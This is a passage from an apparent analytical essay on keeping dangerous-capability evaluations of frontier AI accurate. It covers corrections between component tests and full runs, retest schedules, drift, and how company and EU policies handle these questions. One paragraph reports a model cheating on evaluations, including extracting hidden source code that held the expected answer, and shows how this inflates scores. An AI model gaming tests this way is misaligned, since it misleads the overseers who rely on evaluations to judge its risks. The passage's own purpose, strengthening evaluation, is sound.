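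A correction can fail for the next model when component tests and full runs have different token budgets, as they often do. AISI limits its narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens when it compares models over time, because without the limit recent models succeed too often for the comparison to work. It allows up to 100 million on its 32-step network. If the next model does better than its predecessor with a large budget but about the same with a small one, its full-run success rate will rise more than its component scores, and the old correction will underestimate that rate.

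An evaluator could measure both the component-based prediction and the full-run result at several budgets, and estimate a correction for each budget. A note from METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is fine where more spending hardly changes it, but that elsewhere the metric has to take spending into account. Measuring at several budgets takes more runs, though a single long run can show how far the model had got at 10 million tokens and at 50 million.

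The effect of better tools can also shrink. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with minimal software around them to the best agents built by outside developers, using a benchmark of software tasks. The better software helped most in late 2024, when it raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and the gap later seemed to narrow. AISI isn't sure why. The benchmark may have become too easy, or developers may not have had time to build good software for the newest models. Either way, someone who applied a fixed correction for weak tools in 2024 and kept using it might have overestimated later models.

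If a new model cheats on component tests, a correction learned on an honest predecessor won't account for the inflated scores. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. In its standard setup, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of completing each step of a 32-step pathway honestly, and cheats successfully on half of the component tests it would otherwise fail. It scores 0.95 on the component tests, which predicts full success 19% of the time. If the cheats don't work in full runs, the true rate is 3%.

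The conditions of full runs may also have changed between one model and the next. AISI resumed most of its paused evaluations in October 2026, with real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. Full runs from before August and after October therefore differ in their conditions as well as in the model. The simplest way to separate their effects is to rerun an older model under the new conditions while its developer still makes it available.

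### Sharing a correction between models

Evaluators don't have to choose between using an old correction unchanged and starting again. Emmenegger and colleagues developed a method for combining evidence across related tasks when each has only a few expensive measurements. An evaluator could treat each AI model as a task. For a new model, the method would work like this:

1. Use the full runs of all the other models to learn a curve that converts component-based predictions into expected full-run success.
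2. Apply the curve to the new model's predictions.
3. Make a few full runs of the new model, in scenarios drawn at random, and use them to correct whatever error remains.

Emmenegger and colleagues prove that averaging corrections across tasks gives biased answers when the tasks' errors differ. Their third step avoids this bias, so a misleading curve only widens the interval. They also offer a version that relies more on a task's own data if the other tasks are too different.

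A straight-line adjustment learned from other tasks brings no benefit in large samples. Subtracting 10 points from every prediction, for example, changes both averages in the prediction-powered formula by the same amount, so the change cancels. Rescaling the predictions doesn't help either, because the weight λ adjusts to compensate. Only a curved adjustment, such as the log-odds correction, is worth reusing. In small samples, a scaling factor learned from other tasks might still be useful, because a handful of full runs can't determine λ well.

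Their main application, which had little to do with cyber attacks, used human ratings to study whether language models answered election questions differently depending on what they had been told about the user. Sharing the curve across comparisons made the intervals substantially narrower when ratings were scarce. A curve learned from three or four AI models would be based on much less data.

Hierarchical Bayesian models are another way to share evidence. They treat each AI model's correction as a draw from a common distribution. AISI has published software called HiBayES for applying them to evaluations. Suppose earlier corrections had an average of −0.8 in log odds and a standard deviation of 0.5. A new model with a component-based prediction of 72% would then have an expected full-run success rate of about 54%, with a 95% range from 31% to 76%. If it succeeded in 8 of 10 full runs, the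 estimate would rise to about 64%. If it succeeded in 80 of 100, the estimate would be about 76%, and the earlier corrections would have little effect on it.

Such a range depends on an estimate of how much corrections vary between models. With only three earlier models, a 95% interval for the standard deviation of the corrections runs from about half the estimated value to six times it. The calculation also assumes that the new model comes from the same distribution as the old ones, which is doubtful if its developer has found a better way to train models for long tasks.

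Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a correction carries over from one model to the next on a dangerous pathway. In such a test, evaluators would fix the correction, use it to predict the next model's full-run rate from component scores, and only then do the full runs. The comparisons above for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are informal versions of this test, made after the results were known, and they point in opposite directions.

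Using only earlier models to predict each later one is a harder test of a correction than leaving out one model at a time, and closer to how evaluators would use it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model changed the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but the next two models AISI reported on, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both did substantially better than the trend predicted. A correction could likewise hold up when any one old model is left out and still be wrong for the next model.

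## When to repeat the full runs

Evaluators have to keep doing full runs because a correction that fitted the last few models can be wrong for the next one. They could repeat the runs on fixed dates, whenever the system changes, or when the corrected estimate becomes too uncertain for the decision that depends on it. Company policies and the EU's code of practice mostly combine the first two. A rule based on uncertainty is harder to write because it requires an estimate of how fast a correction goes out of date.

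### A fixed calendar

In the proposal METR published, Righetti suggests trials perhaps twice a year, becoming more frequent over time. He also imagines a continuous trial for use if decision-makers need constant evidence for a while. Researchers would keep recruiting participants and observe how they perform as new models come out.

Models can change a lot in six months. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks frontier models can complete 80% of the time has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4.2), or about 2.7, in six months. AISI's own doubling time for cyber tasks, 4.7 months, gives 2.4. If a model comes out just after one trial starts, its results arrive almost eight months later, because the next trial starts after six months and takes eight weeks. At the 4.2-month doubling time, task length grows about 3.7-fold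 over that wait.

Suppose a model completes two-hour tasks 80% of the time, and its risk of failure is the same for every hour of work. It then completes a 20-hour pathway 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. If six months later it can do 5.4-hour tasks with the same reliability, its success rate on the pathway rises to 44%.

The old correction may still be right despite this improvement, because good component tests would also show much of it, and the component-based prediction would rise too. The full runs need to be repeated only often enough to track changes in the gap between predicted and observed success, which AISI's doubling times don't measure.

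A fixed deadline can also make the tests worse. Anthropic's original safety policy required tests every three months. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a round of tests three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), instead commits Anthropic to reporting every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. The rules for these reports don't set a separate interval for the underlying tests.

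The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, also sets a six-month interval. Developers who sign it agree to update their risk report on their most capable models at least that often. They can skip the update if the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. The update requires a full risk assessment, but developers can reuse earlier parts that are still appropriate, which could include old full runs.

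METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 9 of 12 company policies addressed how often to test.

### Releases that nobody can reverse

Under Righetti's calendar, a developer can release a model months before anyone has tested it in a trial. He accepts this only if the release is meaningfully reversible. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than the benchmarks suggested, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely.

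Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the files that make up the model), anyone can keep a copy and remove its safeguards. A later full run could still reveal a danger, but the developer couldn't take the model back. The full runs therefore have to come before the release, and they have to allow for what other people could do to the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats a release of weights as a reason for new tests and gives fine-tuning (further training) as an example of what those tests should include.

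The condition also fails if the stakes are too high, even when the developer can still change the model. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of some harm, and eight months pass before a trial reveals the problem. The added probability over that time is about 0.08%, which is an expected loss of $8,000 for an attack that would cost $10 million. For a pandemic that would kill ten million people, it is 8,000 expected deaths, and tightening the safeguards afterwards would not undo a pandemic that had already happened.

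The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that reversible deployment mainly helps with risks that grow continuously, because developers then have time to notice and respond. It helps much less with severe harm that comes without warning.

Righetti's third exception applies when the gap between trials is too long. The time needed to respond also matters here. He thinks recent safeguards against misuse in biology probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and he wants developers to have such safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them. Otherwise the risk stays higher for months after the result.

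### Retesting when the system changes

Repeating the full runs after changes, rather than on a fixed schedule, avoids both retesting an unchanged model and delaying the test of a much stronger one. Deciding which changes count is difficult. New tools or a larger token budget can matter as much as a new model.

OpenAI runs automated tests before deploying every new frontier model. Its framework also covers major changes in how people can use an existing model, and minor updates with unexpectedly strong capabilities. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company built more automated tests because it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

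The European Commission's list of reasons to update a risk report includes further training, additional tools, more computing power at the time of use, and serious incidents. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. The code also asks for lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points the developer sets by, for example, time, training compute or stage of development. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the standards for a full assessment.

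Such a rule can miss a series of small changes. Suppose an evaluator retests only when a component score rises by at least five percentage points from one version to the next. Five updates of three points each would raise the score by 15 points without triggering a retest. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) avoids this by comparing each new version with the last one that had a full capability assessment. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and reassesses a later version if the model has improved materially and the improvement could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable.

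Users also get more out of an unchanged model as they find better prompts and build better tools for it. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum suggests treating test results as valid for a limited time. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Repeating the full runs on a fixed schedule is a useful backstop, since there is no new version to trigger a test.

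### Lighter tests for similar models

Full runs for every small update would be impractical, so most of these policies allow developers to rely on earlier work. OpenAI normally requires no extra safety measures for a smaller or fine-tuned version of a model that stayed below its "High" danger threshold, unless there is reason to think the new version is significantly more capable. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and to justify the grouping.

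The EU's code has the most detailed rule. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher, within a negligible margin, on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities;
- it knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

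The reference model must have had a full assessment of its own, unless it was already on the market when the code came out. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes at once, shows that one is safe and applies similar safeguards to another.

This rule mostly assumes that models with equal component scores are equally dangerous. AISI's results include a counterexample, since GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on isolated tasks but was worse at the attack. If GLM-5.2 had been the reference model, Opus 4.6 would still have met the condition on scores. The code's last condition would help only if somebody already knew about the difference. A few full runs of the new model would be a more direct check.

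The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar shortcut within a single model's development. Some developers test a checkpoint thoroughly, then use automated measurements to confirm that later changes stay within acceptable limits. The Forum says these methods are not yet reliable.

### Retesting when the estimate becomes too uncertain

Here is an invented example of the uncertainty rule. After a round of full runs, an evaluator's corrected estimate of a model's success rate is 4.7%, with a standard error of 0.6 in log odds. (That is about the precision of 3 successes in 64 full runs.) The log odds of 4.7% are −3.01, so the upper 95% limit is

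−3.01 + 1.96 × 0.6 = −1.83

which converts to a success rate of 14%.

Suppose the developer releases new models with the same component-based prediction. The correction may change with each release, so the evaluator assumes that each one adds an independent random drift with a standard deviation of 0.4 in log odds. Variances of independent errors add, so after k releases the standard error has grown from 0.6 to √(0.6² + k × 0.4²).

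| Releases since the full runs | Standard error (log odds) | Upper 95% limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 23% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 26% |

The estimate stays at 4.7% throughout. If the developer would need stronger safeguards for any model that might succeed 25% of the time, the old full runs are good enough for three releases, and the evaluator should do new ones before the fourth.

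In practice, the component scores will usually rise as well. If each release raises the component-based prediction by 0.3 in log odds, the corrected estimate for the first new model is 6.2%, but the upper limit is 21% and rises to 31% at the second release. The uncertainty rule therefore responds to both changes in component scores and the number of releases since anyone last checked the correction.

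Doing more full runs at the start doesn't help for long. Four times as many would halve the initial standard error to 0.3, but would only delay the upper limit from passing 25% until the sixth release instead of the fourth. Once drift accounts for most of the uncertainty, spreading the runs over several releases is better than doing them all at once.

The calculation is also optimistic if the drift tends to go in one direction. Independent changes partly cancel, but newer models might keep getting better at joining steps, and those changes would add up. If the true correction rose by 0.4 at every release, the actual success rate would be about 20% after four releases, while the evaluator's estimate would still be 4.7%.

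When the limit is crossed, the developer could treat the model as dangerous instead of having the evaluator make more full runs. After a few days of internal results and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. If the safeguards are ready and inexpensive, applying them may cost less than another full run. More full runs are worth making when their results could change the developer's decision.

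Google's policy has something close to an uncertainty rule. It sets "alert thresholds" below its danger levels to warn when a model could reach a danger level before the next full assessment. If progress is too fast for the safety buffer between the two, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. The policy gives no formula for the buffer's size.

### Estimating the drift

The drift of 0.4 per release in the example was a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. The upper limit would first pass 25% at the fifteenth release if the drift were 0.2, and at the first release if it were 0.8.

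Evaluators can estimate drift only by doing full runs on several models and measuring how much the correction changes. Some of that change will be due to chance. If each model's correction has a standard error of 0.6, the difference between two of them has a standard error of 0.85, about twice the drift of 0.4 that evaluators are looking for. By a rough calculation, they would need about 300 separate pairs of successive models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that drift from none.

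The evaluators would need fewer pairs if they measured each model more precisely. With standard errors of 0.2, about ten pairs would be enough. Reaching that precision at a success rate of 30% would take about 120 full runs per model, even if the component scores contain no error. That many runs may be feasible on a simulated network, but they are hard to imagine in a laboratory trial.

The public data are far from sufficient. If the isolated scores are multiplied together, Irregular's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra imply that the correction changed by about 0.9 in log odds in one generation. AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 imply a difference of 0.1 or 0.7, depending on whether GPT-5.5 completed the corporate network three times or twice. Those two models come from different developers, so the difference doesn't measure drift between successive releases. With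 ten full runs of each model, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 1.

An evaluator using the rule today therefore has to choose a value for the drift and defend it. They could reasonably try several values and report how the retest date changes. They shouldn't start with a low value just because no one has demonstrated a large drift, since no one could have detected one from the data.

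### When the component tests reach their maximum

Recent models pass some component tests nearly every time, including the longest ones in AISI's narrow cyber suite. Scores on these tests can't show further improvement, so a rule that requires a retest only when scores rise will never trigger one. Under the EU's code, two models that both score 100% on a benchmark would count as equal on it, even if they perform differently in full runs.

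Saturation also makes the correction drift faster. In the earlier 20-hour pathway example, success rose from 11% to 44% in six months, an increase of 1.9 in log odds. If the component-based prediction had stayed the same, a drift of 0.4 per release would have been far too low unless the developer was releasing models very often.

The Frontier Model Forum says that developers typically respond to saturation by making harder versions of a test or finding new tasks. This restores the warning, but the correction estimated for the old tests doesn't apply to the new ones. The simplest solution is to give the new component tests to a model that already has full-run results, while that model is still available, and estimate a new correction by comparing the two sets of results.

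### Small sets of full runs on every release

Evaluators can also watch for change directly by repeating a small, fixed group of full runs, called a sentinel set, on every release between the larger rounds. They use the results to decide when a larger round is needed.

Suppose the model from the earlier example succeeds 4.7% of the time, and the evaluator makes ten sentinel runs of each new release. Retesting after a single success would cause a false alarm 38% of the time when nothing had changed. Requiring at least two successes is more practical.

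| True success rate of the new model | Chance of two or more successes in ten runs |
| --- | --- |
| 4.7% (no change) | 8% |
| 15% | 46% |
| 30% | 85% |

Ten runs would usually catch a jump to 30% but would miss a rise to 15% more than half the time. A sentinel set is therefore better at detecting sudden jumps than slow drift. The uncertainty rule handles slow drift better. Even if nothing changed, checking four releases would produce at least one false alarm more than a quarter of the time.

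A good sentinel scenario is one where current models occasionally succeed or get most of the way. Zero Energy would no longer be much use, because OpenAI's newest models have solved it in every finished run. Because evaluators wouldn't choose the scenario at random, they shouldn't use its result to correct the average over all scenarios. They should also keep it private, since a model that had seen the solution in training would set off the alarm without being generally more capable.

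For laboratory work, the nearest equivalent is Righetti's continuous trial. If a few people started every month, organisers could compare those who began before a new model came out with those who began after. They would still need to assign some people to work without AI throughout, because the rest of the internet changes too. With full success rates around 5%, organisers would need a long time to detect anything except a large jump, so they would probably have to track single tasks as well.

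### Does anyone require the check?

The testing rules in these company policies and in the EU code's measure on model evaluations don't explicitly require developers to compare component-based predictions with full runs and calculate the error.

OpenAI comes closest. Its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach, pairs the automated tests with "deep dives" meant to validate their results. Deep dives can include laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations, but they are optional. If the automated scores stay below their warning levels, OpenAI's internal safety group can decide that a model hasn't reached the threshold and recommend nothing further.

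OpenAI is therefore most likely to check its automated tests when their results look alarming. Those checks can reveal false alarms, but a score that is falsely low may never be checked. An occasional deep dive on a randomly chosen model with low scores would check for falsely reassuring scores too.

The newer Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code, also combines automated tests before deployment with further evidence to validate them. Its section on deciding whether risks are acceptable doesn't specify how often OpenAI should gather that evidence, or require any of it to come from a full run.

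Anthropic's policy leaves the choice of evaluations open because, the company says, it can't yet specify in much detail which ones will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The company's reports must explain the evidence and reasoning, so an outside reviewer could ask how well the component tests predict the results of full runs. Google's assessment process uses outside evaluations and monitoring after release, but it doesn't mention comparing component tests with full runs either.

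The EU's code lists simulations and human uplift studies as examples of evaluation methods but requires neither. It does require evaluations to have external validity, which broadly means that their results should hold outside the test. One could read that as a reason to do full runs. Developers must also update a risk report if something materially undermines the external validity of their evaluations. If a published trial showed that a benchmark had badly underestimated what people could do with a model, a regulator could argue that every developer relying on that benchmark had to review its risk report.

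The Frontier Model Forum describes nearly the whole procedure, though only as a practice that developers may adopt. It suggests periodically simulating large parts of a threat scenario, instead of doing so for each release, and applying the results to representative models. Developers can then use the simulations to learn which scores on narrower tests correspond to success in a realistic setting.
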